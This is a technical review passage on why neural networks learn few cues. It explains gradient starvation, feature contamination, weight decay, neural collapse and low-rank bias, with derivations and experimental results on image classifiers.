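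The proof relies on strong assumptions, including linearly separable classes and hidden units that already respond to only one class before training. The researchers also tested photographs in which they had brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats. A standard network classified every altered test picture correctly, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. They attribute this to brightness being a more frequent cue than others, such as whiskers. But brightness is also very easy to extract, and the researchers measured only the final accuracy, so the test cannot show whether frequency or ease of extraction mattered, or whether the gradients for the other cues faded.

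### The formal theory

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea into a general definition and a theorem. Their analysis uses a *linearised* network. In the limit of very wide layers, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, each weight moves so little during training that the output is close to a linear function of the weights:

$$\hat y = \Phi_0\,\theta .$$

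Here $\theta$ lists how far each weight has moved from its starting value, and $\hat y$ lists the resulting changes in the scores, one per training example. Row $i$ of $\Phi_0$ contains the derivatives of the score on example $i$ with respect to all the weights. These derivatives are the network's tangent features. Multiplying each row by its label and taking the singular value decomposition gives

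$$Y\Phi_0 = U S V^{\top},$$

where $Y$ is the diagonal matrix of labels. Each row of $V^{\top}$ is a direction in which the weights can move. Its singular value $s_j$ is its strength, and the entry $U_{ij}$ is its weight in example $i$. The paper calls these directions features, although they are not channels of a layer; "tangent directions" avoids the confusion.

The network's response to the tangent directions is

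$$z = U^{\top}Y\hat y = S V^{\top}\theta .$$

Since $Y\hat y$ is the list of margins, $z_j$ measures how much of the margins comes from direction $j$. Writing $z_j^{*}$ for its value at the end of training, Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation as a negative derivative: direction $i$ starves direction $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^{*}}{d(s_i^2)}<0 .$$

In other words, making one direction stronger leaves the trained network responding less to another.

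To find $z^{*}$, they add weight decay with coefficient $\lambda$ (unrelated to the frequency above) and rewrite the problem with one variable $\alpha_i$ per training example. At the optimum, $\alpha_i$ equals $\sigma(-m_i)$, the same weight that multiplies every gradient. The variables follow the equations

$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt}=\eta\left[\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_k K_{ik}\,\alpha_k\right],\qquad K=US^2U^{\top},$$

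where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The logarithm is the margin that would give example $i$ the weight $\alpha_i$, and the sum is the margin that all the examples together produce for it. Training ends when the two agree, and the response is then $z^{*}=\frac{1}{\lambda}S^2U^{\top}\alpha^{*}$.

The entry $K_{ik}$ measures how much learning from example $k$ raises the margin of example $i$. If $K_{ik}$ is zero for every pair of different examples, each $\alpha_i$ evolves independently of the others. This happens when all the directions are equally strong, or when each direction occurs in a single example. Otherwise the examples affect one another, and so do the directions.

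Theorem 2 covers the simplest coupled case, with two tangent directions and

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix},$$

where the angle $\varphi$ is small and positive and $\sin\varphi$ measures the coupling. If $s_1^2>s_2^2$, then $dz_2^{*}/d(s_1^2)<0$, so the stronger direction starves the weaker one. Strengthening direction 1 raises the margins of both examples. That lowers the weight of the second example, which is the main source of training signal for direction 2.

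The paper illustrates this with a larger coupling, $\sin\varphi=0.6$, holding $s_2$ at 2 while $s_1$ rises from 2 to 6. With a weight-decay coefficient of 1, for example, the equations give a rise in $z_1^{*}$ from 1.46 to 3.62 and a fall in $z_2^{*}$ from 0.21 to 0.16. The weaker direction loses about a quarter of its response, a much smaller loss than in the two-layer model above, whose weights grow in proportion to their size.

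The theorem assumes a linearised network, two classes and two directions. Its proof also requires weak coupling and uses an approximation suited to light weight decay. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to each pair of directions in a larger problem, and they ran all their experiments on ordinary networks outside the linearised regime. They also tested a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores.

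Another limit is that the theorem compares only the endpoints of training. The equations for $\alpha$ reach the same endpoint as gradient descent on the weights, but by a different path. Şirin and colleagues also point out that the paper does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

A single tangent direction can contain more than one cue. In the two-cue example, every labelled row of the linear model's $\Phi_0$ is (3, 1), so the only tangent direction contains both cues. The theorem therefore does not apply, even though the weak cue contributes only a ninth as much as the strong one. To apply the theorem to grass and shape, a researcher would first have to show that they correspond to different tangent directions.

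### What squared loss changes

The ratios in the two-cue example do not depend on the logistic loss. The derivation used only the accumulated weight $T$, and any loss that depends only on the margin gives both cues the same $T$. Changing the loss changes how fast the model moves along its path and where it stops.

Squared loss, $(1-m)^2$, stops learning at a margin of 1, where the gradient for both cues is exactly zero. Under logistic loss, the gradient there would only be small. In the one-layer model, the cues contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to this margin. In the two-layer model with starting products of 0.001, the weak cue contributes about 0.007. Squared loss therefore does not protect the weak cue when two cues always occur together with the same strengths.

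The two losses behave differently once the training examples differ from one another. In a linearised network with squared loss, the error along each tangent direction shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. Weak directions take longer, so stopping early can leave them unlearned. But strengthening direction 1 has no effect on $z_2^{*}$, so there is no starvation by Pezeshki and colleagues' definition. They conjecture that this is why some researchers have found networks trained with squared error to be more robust, but they did not test this.

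The *hinge loss*, $\max(0,1-m)$, gives each example full weight until its margin reaches 1 and none afterwards. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that a network reaches a given confidence much faster with hinge loss than with cross-entropy. In the two-cue example, training with hinge loss stops at the same point as with squared loss and leaves the same imbalance between the cues.

### When no cue classifies every example

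The argument for starvation is strongest when one cue is enough to classify all the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this by training a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on points in two crescent-shaped classes. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then separated them almost entirely by the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

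A short calculation shows how much signal an imperfect cue leaves. Suppose the strong cue points to the right class in 90% of examples and to the wrong one in 10%, while the weak cue is always right. Before the model has learned anything from the weak cue, the strong one gives margins of $u$ and $-u$. It stops growing when the pushes from the two groups cancel:

$$0.9\,\sigma(-u)=0.1\,\sigma(u),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\log 9\approx 2.2 .$$

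The examples it gets right then have a weight of 0.1 each, and the exceptions 0.9. The average weight is 0.18, about 27 times the weight at a margin of 5, and half of it comes from the exceptions. The weak cue keeps growing, and because it alone fits every example, a linear model trained for long enough ends up relying mainly on it.

For a cue with accuracy $q$, the average weight at this point is $2q(1-q)$. This falls to 0.02 at 99% accuracy and 0.002 at 99.9%, so an almost perfect cue can limit the learning of other cues nearly as much as a perfect one.

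Large networks can also memorise the exceptions. Those examples then get large margins too and stop providing signal for the weak cue. This is consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks kept using a noisy linear cue and fitted most of the training examples where it was uninformative.

The gradient-based account may also help explain why networks change their preferred cue as the training set grows. Marty and colleagues attribute the change to the length of the shortest description of the data, without reference to gradients. But a larger dataset also contains more exceptions for a network to memorise, and these exceptions may supply gradient for longer. Both accounts could be right, and varying the number of exceptions in a dataset of fixed size would help to separate them.

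When cues are imperfect, poor accuracy after a distribution shift does not by itself establish starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the part of the training set. They had flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so digit shape matched the label only 75% of the time. The network's accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% on test images where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. But colour was the more reliable cue in training, so even an ideal classifier for those data would follow it whenever the two cues disagreed.

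### Networks whose features move

Training a linearised network reweights its existing tangent features but does not create new ones, so a theory that assumes linearisation can describe which features a network selects but not how it forms them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) still makes this assumption, using the NTK regime to explain simplicity bias under logistic loss. It also assumes that separate subnetworks process the reliable and the misleading cues.

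*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) analyses a two-layer convolutional network whose features change during training. The network uses a smoothed ReLU and is trained with cross-entropy from random starting weights. The data are "multi-view", meaning that each class has several cues and most but not all examples contain more than one.

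*Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) summarises the mechanism with an example. The network first learns one cue for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% lack the learned cues, but they are too few for the network to learn new cues from, so it memorises them.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that such a network reaches zero training error but has a test error between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, where $\mu$ is a constant that depends on the data. Averaging enough independently trained networks reduces the test error to at most $0.01\mu$, because networks with different random starting weights learn different cues. This result comes closest of these to proving starvation in a network that learns its own features, but it holds only for a particular type of artificial data.

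Their experiments on real images are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, a single small ResNet averaged 76.38% accuracy and an ensemble of ten reached 81.13%, but training the sum of ten such networks as one model gave 73.18%. Starvation could explain why joint training didn't produce the ensemble's benefit. All ten networks in the joint model share one margin, so a cue found by any of them reduces the signal for the rest, whereas each separately trained network has to fit the data on its own. Starvation does not explain why the joint model did worse than a single network.

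Linearised networks behaved differently. With one linearised ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 69.15% for the best single model, 73.29% for the ensemble and 74.71% for the jointly trained sum. A theory of linearised networks may therefore miss part of what happens in ordinary ones.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* proves a simplicity bias without making structural assumptions about the data. The proof approximates the early training of a network with small weights by a simpler function that depends on the data but not on the number of hidden units, and links what the network learns to the extreme points of that function. The results do not explicitly identify the learned features.

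Direct measurements of the gradients are rarer. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) tracked them in networks that combine images with another type of data about items linked in a graph. When both types of data shared one loss, the gradient reaching the weaker image branch rose briefly and then faded early. The paper attributes this to the dominant branch having already reduced the shared error. Giving each branch its own loss sustained the gradient. This supports the starvation account, but an added loss supplies its own gradient, so part of the difference would appear even without starvation.

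Şirin and colleagues report that Chiang and colleagues also found simplicity bias in optimisers that do not use gradients. On one of Shah and colleagues' artificial tasks, the simple solution occupied a region of weight space about a million times as large as the complex one, so a search is far more likely to find it. Gradient starvation may strengthen a preference for simple solutions that would exist without it.

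### Feature contamination

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a different mechanism from starvation, in which a network learns a useful cue but also picks up useless features with it. In the paper's model, each input is a sum of perpendicular components. The core components change sign with the label and are enough to predict it perfectly. The background components vary independently of the label but are never negative in training.

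The mechanism depends on ReLU units, which pass back no gradient when their input is negative. As training proceeds, many hidden units come to respond to nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. Take a unit that responds only to cows. Cow photographs push it to respond more strongly to everything in them, including the background. Photographs without cows would push the other way, but the unit is inactive on them. For background component $j$, with strength $z_j$ in the input, the average push is proportional to

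$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf 1_{\text{cow}}-\mathbf 1_{\text{no cow}})\,\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}\,z_j\big].$$

If the classes are equally common and $z_j$ averages 0.5 in both, this average is 0.25 for the cow unit. For a linear unit, which is always active, the contributions from the two classes cancel and the average is zero.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained with hinge loss and weight decay learns both core and background components in the same units. Its loss is almost zero on data like the training data, but stays high if the background components turn negative, because they suppress the units that carry the core cues. A linear network trained under the same conditions learns almost none of the background.

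The researchers connect this to an experiment in which they trained new networks to reproduce the representations of CLIP and similar pretrained models, which cope well with distribution shifts. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Starvation by an easy cue for the label is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because the copies had to match a whole vector for each image, and a single cue would not be enough for that.

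There is less direct evidence that contamination caused the shortfall. The copied networks had units that responded selectively to a few classes, as the theory requires, and these units were less selective on shifted images. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with red padding unrelated to the label also learned visibly different features. But the copies learned only from the training images, and many functions that match CLIP on those images could differ from it elsewhere. None of these tests measures how much of the lost accuracy contamination caused.

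Both mechanisms can operate in the same network, and they need different tests. If starvation is the cause, and learning grass has kept the network from learning shape, removing grass from the training pictures should let it learn shape. If contamination is the cause, removing the strongest cue may not help, because the network would pick up irrelevant background along with whatever cue it learned next.

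## Why does training discard features it already had?

Gradient starvation can keep a network from learning a new cue, but it does not remove a cue the network already uses. Yet networks do lose features, as in some layers of Hermann and Lampinen's networks, where shape was harder to recover after training than before. Something else must weaken these features, and weight decay is the best-studied candidate.

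*Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2023) gives a plain version of the argument. If removing a feature does not raise the lowest training loss that a linear classifier can reach with the network's features, that feature adds nothing on the training data. Minimising the loss then does not require keeping it, and it may disappear as the weights change. Weight decay speeds this up by pulling every weight towards zero at each step. This can happen even to a feature that would be valuable on other data, because the training loss does not depend on that data.

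### How weight decay removes a working cue

The two-layer model used above to explain gradient starvation also shows that weight decay can remove a cue that predicts the label perfectly. Add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a_i^2+b_i^2)$ for each cue, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are its incoming and outgoing weights. If the weights start out balanced, their products $p_i=a_ib_i$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=2p_i\big(s_i\,\sigma(-m)-\lambda\big).$$

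The strong cue, with $s_1=3$, stops growing when $3\sigma(-m)=\lambda$. At that point the weak cue, with $s_2=1$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_2}{dt}=2p_2\left(\frac{\lambda}{3}-\lambda\right)=-\frac{4}{3}\lambda\,p_2,$$

so it decays exponentially towards zero. A large head start only delays this, because the ratio $p_1/p_2$ grows throughout training. If the strong cue were missing from the data, the weak one would survive. With $\lambda=0.01$, it would settle at a margin of 4.6 and stay there.

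A model with one layer of weights keeps both cues because its penalty, the sum of squared weights, is lower when the margin is spread over several weights. In this model, the weak cue supplies a tenth of the margin. With two layers, the penalty for a product $p$ of two weights is smallest when both equal $\sqrt p$, where it is $\lambda p$. This penalty is proportional to the product, so spreading the margin over both cues doesn't lower it, and the solution with the smallest penalty uses only the cue that gives the most margin per unit of $p$.

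For the same reason, weight decay does not remove duplicate channels. If two channels compute the same thing, the penalty is the same whether each has a product of 0.5 or one has a product of 1 and the other has 0. Weight decay can therefore reduce the number of directions in a layer while leaving hundreds of duplicate channels.

### The weight-decay experiment

Zhang and Bottou tested the effect on real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with or without weight decay, then trained a linear probe on its features to classify the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They also did the reverse, training the network on CIFAR-100 and the probe on CIFAR-10.

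| Network trained on | Weight decay | Accuracy on its own task | Probe accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 91.4% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 94.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 70.4% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 76.8% | 75.9% |

In both cases, weight decay improved accuracy on the original task but made the features less useful for the other task, where accuracy fell by 20.5 percentage points for the network trained on ten classes and only 3 points for the one trained on 100. This fits the limit of $C-1$ directions under neural collapse, since nine directions can preserve far less information for another task than 99. However, Zhang and Bottou did not measure the number of directions.

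The experiment compares finished networks, so the network with weight decay may never have learned the features it lacks. A low probe score can also mean that the information is faint rather than gone, because a probe trained for a fixed time learns slowly from weak directions. The strength of the decay is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 0.0005 in one place and 0.00004 in another. On the paper's training schedule, a weight with no gradient would shrink to a few billionths of its original size at the higher value, but only to about a fifth at the lower one.

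Another experiment in the paper comes closer to showing that networks lose features they once had. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 with a high learning rate and saved five copies at regular intervals during a single run. They combined the features of the five copies to classify new categories from one or five examples each. The combination did substantially better than the best single copy, and about as well as features from five separately trained networks. The researchers concluded that the network finds diverse features and then abandons them. But combining several noisy versions of the same features could also help, and the experiment does not identify which features disappeared.

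Something similar can happen after pretraining. In one experiment, ten pretrained networks that were joined and then fine-tuned together to identify species reached 64.4% accuracy, hardly better than the 64.2% of a single network. Fine-tuning each network separately before joining them gave 69.1%. The researchers attribute the difference to joint training making the initially rich features poorer.

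### Treating the features as free variables

The two-cue model has only two directions. To find out how many directions survive in a real classifier's last layer, researchers use the *unconstrained features model*. It leaves out the layers that compute the features and optimises each training example's feature vector directly, with no restriction on its value. Researchers justify this on the grounds that a very large network can produce almost any features on its training data.

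Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed this model with cross-entropy. Suppose there are $C$ classes with $n$ examples each. Let $H$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors $h_{k,i}$, where $i$ numbers the examples of class $k$. Leaving out the constants $b$, the problem is

$$\min_{W,H}\;\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(Wh_{k,i},k)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert_F^2 .$$

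The loss depends only on the matrix of scores, $Z=WH$. Many pairs of $W$ and $H$ give the same scores, and the penalties favour the cheapest pair. Its cost is

$$\min_{WH=Z}\left(\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert_F^2\right)=\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\;\lVert Z\rVert_*,\qquad \lVert Z\rVert_*=\sum_j s_j,$$

where the $s_j$ are the singular values of $Z$. Their sum is called the *nuclear norm*. To see where it comes from, consider a single direction of strength $s$. It combines a strength $a$ in $W$ with a strength $b$ in $H$, where $ab=s$. The cost $(\lambda_Wa^2+\lambda_Hb^2)/2$ is lowest when its two terms are equal, and it is then $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,s$. Adding up the directions gives the formula.

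Penalising the squared sizes of $W$ and $H$ therefore amounts to penalising each direction in the scores in proportion to its strength. The derivation of which directions survive has four steps.

1. Variation that does not affect the scores disappears. Suppose two cows have the feature vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and $W$ uses only the first number. Setting the second number to zero reduces the sum of squares from 2.5 to 2 and changes no score.

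2. Variation within a class that does affect the scores disappears too. Swapping the score columns of two cows changes neither the loss nor the nuclear norm. Both are convex, which means that averaging several solutions cannot give a higher cost than the average of their costs. Averaging over every ordering of the cows gives each cow the same scores, so the differences between cows were not needed.

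3. At most $C-1$ directions remain. There are now only $C$ different columns, one per class. Adding the same number to all of an example's scores does not change its softmax probabilities, so each column can add up to zero without raising the cost. Columns of length $C$ that add up to zero span at most $C-1$ directions, and the cheapest $H$ has no more directions than $Z$.

4. With balanced classes, these directions are equally strong. Exchanging two classes leaves the cost unchanged, so we can average over all such exchanges as well. The result is a multiple of $I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, repeated for every example, which has $C-1$ equal singular values.

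This is the evenly spaced arrangement of neural collapse, and the argument shows that it is one of the solutions that minimise the training objective. Zhu and colleagues proved that every minimiser has this form if the layer has at least $C$ channels, unless the penalties are so strong that they shrink everything to zero. They also proved that, with more than $C$ channels, the objective can be decreased from every other point where the gradient vanishes, so an optimiser is unlikely to get stuck elsewhere.

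A ten-class network should therefore need very few channels in its last layer. Zhu and colleagues reduced that layer to ten channels in a ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Both did about as well as the wider versions.

### Real features are not free

This model treats features as free variables, but real networks have to compute them from the input. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) points out that the model therefore cannot explain how the data affect collapse. Its predictions would be the same for photographs of cows as for random noise. Ordinary weight decay also applies to the weights, and researchers rarely penalise the size of the features themselves.

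Zhu and colleagues reply that the weights set an upper limit on the size of the features when the inputs are bounded, so penalising the weights indirectly penalises the features. This does not make the two penalties equivalent, but in their tests a ResNet-18 collapsed in a similar way under both. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.4% with the usual penalty on weights and 77.9% with the penalty on features. They also trained networks on random labels and found that wider ones fitted the labels better and collapsed more completely. The structure of the images therefore matters little to collapse on the training set if the network is large enough.

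Hong and Ling included the input data in their model, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They found that the solution minimising the training objective can fail to collapse however wide the layer is. Whether it collapses depends on the number of examples, the number of input dimensions, and how far apart the classes are compared with the noise within them.

In a collapsed ReLU layer, each active unit responds to only one class and gives the same output for every training example of that class. With only one hidden layer, the weights must produce this output directly from the raw inputs. For a class with 5,000 images, a unit must satisfy 5,000 equations with one weight per input dimension, which is usually impossible if there are only a few hundred dimensions. Tightly clustered classes make this easier. With a second hidden layer, collapse occurs as long as the first layer is wide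 enough. This supports the free-features assumption for deeper networks, but Hong and Ling still penalise the size of the features, and they do not study whether training reaches the global minimum.

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, propose a mechanism that depends on the data throughout. For a predictor $f$ with $N$ training examples, they compute

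$$M=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x}^{\top}.$$

The matrix $M$ records the directions in which a small change to the input changes the output. If the prediction depends on grass but not on coat texture, $M$ is large in the direction of grass and zero in the direction of texture. Multiplying the features by $M^{1/2}$ therefore strengthens the grass feature and deletes the texture feature.

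The researchers built networks by repeating this operation. At each layer, they fitted a predictor to the current features, multiplied the features by $M^{1/2}$ and passed the result through an untrained random layer. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, the features were close to complete neural collapse after 18 layers. Only the multiplication drew features of the same class closer together, and the random layers partly reversed this effect.

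Earlier work found that the weights of ordinary trained networks resemble $M$. Beaglehole and colleagues found that multiplication by the weight matrices, rather than the activation functions, caused most of the tightening in ordinary networks started from small weights. A layer can therefore discard whatever the rest of the network does not use, which may be how real networks approach the solution that the free-features model predicts.

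Collapse may have causes other than weight decay. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, studied networks that predict several continuous numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints. With little or no weight decay, the features usually varied in more directions than there were outputs, and stronger decay removed the extra directions. But dropout and greater depth could also cause collapse when decay was weak or absent. These were regression networks, so the result may not carry over to classifiers.

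### Why depth favours even fewer directions

With only $W$ and $H$ in the model, the cost of a direction is proportional to its strength. Adding layers changes this. Suppose $M$ matrices, now a count that includes the feature matrix, multiply together to produce the scores, with no activation functions between them. A direction of strength $s$ is cheapest when each matrix contributes $s^{1/M}$, so with equal penalties the total cost is proportional to

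$$\frac{M}{2}\sum_j s_j^{2/M}.$$

When $M$ is 2, this penalty is the nuclear norm. As $M$ grows, $s^{2/M}$ approaches 1 for any positive strength $s$, so a weak direction adds almost as much to the penalty as a strong one. The penalty is then approximately the number of directions in use, so using a few strong directions instead of many weak ones lowers it.

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, use a simple alternative to neural collapse in which the classes form pairs. For example, one direction might separate cows from horses and another cats from dogs. A cow gets a score of 1 for "cow", −1 for "horse" and 0 for everything else, so the right class wins by at least 1. With ten classes, this takes five directions of strength 2, while neural collapse with the same minimum lead takes nine of strength 1.

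| Matrices multiplied together, $M$ | Neural collapse, $\sum_j s_j^{2/M}$ | Five pairs, $\sum_j s_j^{2/M}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.7 |

With two matrices, neural collapse has a smaller penalty than the pairs, but with three or more its penalty is larger. The pairs also fit the labels slightly better at this scale, because a cow's score for "cow" is 2 higher than its score for "horse".

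In principle, two directions are enough for any number of classes. If the class means are spaced evenly around a circle and the network scores each class by how closely an example points towards its mean, the correct class always scores highest. But with 1,000 means on a circle of radius 1, it scores only about 0.00002 higher than the next class, so the features or weights would have to be enormous to make the network confident. Garrod and Keating proved that as the number of layers grows and the penalty weakens fast enough, at most two directions keep a non-negligible share of the strength in the optimal solution.

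Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, had already shown that neural collapse in every layer need not be optimal. They used squared error and ReLU units, and built a solution in which each class corresponds to a pair of shared directions. Five directions form ten pairs, enough for ten classes, and the number of directions needed grows only with the square root of the number of classes. This solution has a lower loss than neural collapse when at least three weight layers follow the free features and there are at least ten classes, or with four layers and six classes.

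This solution has the fewest directions in the middle layers. The last ReLU turns the five directions back into ten so that the final classifier can fit the labels. Measuring only the last layer could therefore miss most of the reduction. The lost directions are those between classes. Súkeník and colleagues proved that, in the last layer, giving all examples of a class the same features remains optimal.

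The same pattern appeared in trained networks. In a ResNet-20 followed by five fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with strong weight decay, the effective ranks of the five layers were 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73, from first to last. On handwritten digits, the class means in one layer spanned between five and seven directions. Neural collapse would give ten when the overall mean is not subtracted, as here.

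Late layers in ordinary classifiers also remove variation during training. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) measured the ratio of within-class to between-class variation in each layer. This ratio tended to rise in early layers and fall in late ones, relative to its value after the first epoch. The researchers could replace the late layers with a small classifier partway through training and still reach comparable accuracy.

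Depth can also produce low rank without training discarding any features, as in the networks that Gowda and Mittal found stuck with a single direction from the start. In 64-layer networks, the low-rank state began at about layer 4 on average, or layer 16 with residual connections. The theory of depth is also incomplete because it still lacks a full account of low-rank bias that includes activation functions, as Zangrando (2026) notes in *Emergence and Stability of Deep Neural Collapse*.

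### Why neural collapse persists

If solutions with fewer directions have a lower regularised loss, we need to explain why researchers so often observe neural collapse. Garrod and Keating addressed this for cross-entropy, mostly in a model with free features followed by linear layers. They confirmed that neural collapse does not minimise the regularised loss when there are at least four classes and three weight layers, or six classes and two layers. But with a small enough penalty, the loss at some neural-collapse solutions has zero gradient and does not curve downwards in any direction. Gradient descent can settle there even though a better solution exists.

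Neural collapse is also more likely in wider networks. In Garrod and Keating's simulations, it was unlikely in narrow networks and became more common with greater width or weaker weight decay. Súkeník and colleagues found the same tendencies. Garrod and Keating offer a heuristic explanation for the effect of width. Many settings of the weights produce the same scores, and in wide networks the set of settings that gives neural collapse has more dimensions than the set that gives a solution with fewer directions, which may make training more likely to end in collapse. For ten classes and an alternative solution with five directions, the ratio of the two dimensions approaches 9/5 as width grows.

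Low-rank solutions also occur under cross-entropy. When Garrod and Keating added linear layers to a ResNet-20 and penalised the features directly, the solution had only three singular values above one millionth on CIFAR-10 and four on handwritten digits.

### Gradient noise, learning rate and augmentation

Training usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, which makes it noisy. Garrod and Keating cite Galanti and colleagues' finding that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all led to lower-rank networks. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who studied linear networks that fill in missing entries of a matrix and found that noisy gradient descent with weight decay can jump from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one but not back.

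The two-layer model suggests why such a loss would be hard to reverse. Each of a cue's two weights has a gradient proportional to the other weight, so once both are zero, their gradients are exactly zero on every batch and noise cannot move them away from zero. In a real network, other weights might rebuild the feature.

The effect of the learning rate is less consistent. Súkeník and colleagues found that higher rates led to fewer directions in the free-features model and in networks whose features they penalised directly. With ordinary weight decay, they found no clear relationship, partly because training failed at high rates. Neural collapse also does not require a particular optimiser. Zhu and colleagues observed it with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and the curvature-based method L-BFGS, although the networks differed in accuracy on new images.

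There is very little evidence on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. In principle, it should give a network more variation to discard, because cropping or flipping a picture doesn't change its label. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without random crops and flips, and the variation within classes collapsed in both cases. They were testing whether the final classifier could stay fixed during training, so the results do not establish whether augmentation removes features the network would otherwise have kept.

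## Do correlated features mean that the classifier relies on few cues?

A classifier can have highly correlated features without relying on few cues, and vice versa. For example, a layer whose only feature is $x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ measures grass and $x_2$ measures body shape, has a single direction but uses both cues.

For the reverse case, let $x_1$ follow a standard normal distribution, and let three features be

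$$h_1=x_1,\qquad h_2=x_1^2-1,\qquad h_3=x_1^3-3x_1 .$$

Each of the three features has a mean of zero, and no two of them are correlated. For example, the average of $h_1h_3$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_1^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]=3-3=0$. Once rescaled to equal variance, they have an effective rank of exactly 3. But all three depend only on $x_1$, so a classifier built on them relies on one cue.

Rank does limit what a new final layer can repair. Suppose grass and cow shape are each +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the only feature is 3 × grass + shape. A cow on grass gets 4 and a cow on a beach gets −2, while an empty field gets 2 and an empty beach gets −4. No threshold separates the cows from the empty scenes. If grass and shape had separate features, a new final layer could ignore grass.

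*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that, for neural networks in general, geometric analysis alone may not reveal that a model has learned a misleading correlation.

### Present, available or used?

A cue is *present* in the features if some function of them recovers it, and *available* if a linear classifier can recover it. It is *used* if changing it changes the classifier's output. Each common test for a cue checks only some of these properties.

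A cue-swap test measures whether a classifier uses a cue, but it can miss a cue when the remaining ones are enough to keep the prediction the same. A classifier that computes grass + shape + texture gives a typical cow picture a score of 3. Swapping any one cue lowers the score to 1, which still means "cow". Because the prediction doesn't change, the classifier seems to use none of the three cues, so the experimenter should record the scores as well.

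In a *cue-conflict test*, each picture combines cues from two classes, and the experimenter counts how often the prediction follows each cue. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4% of these pictures.

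This test compares how much the classifier uses two cues, but gives little evidence of what its features contain. Another ResNet-50 was trained on ordinary photographs and versions with the texture removed, then trained further on ordinary photographs. It followed shape in 20.5% of the conflicting pictures, slightly less often than the standard network, but was more accurate on the other image sets in the comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that its features captured shape well but that its final layer still gave more weight to texture.

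Removing a cue tests whether the classifier can work without it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the original images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, original pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Match the bird in 50% of pictures | 91.9% | 94.7% |
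| Match the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Match the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained only on birds in their usual habitats recognised birds well once the background was removed. It had learned a working bird cue, but a conflicting background could override it. Removing part of an image can give misleading results when the blank area resembles a cue. For example, if a picture normally contains a handwritten 0 or 1, the network may classify a blacked-out digit as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

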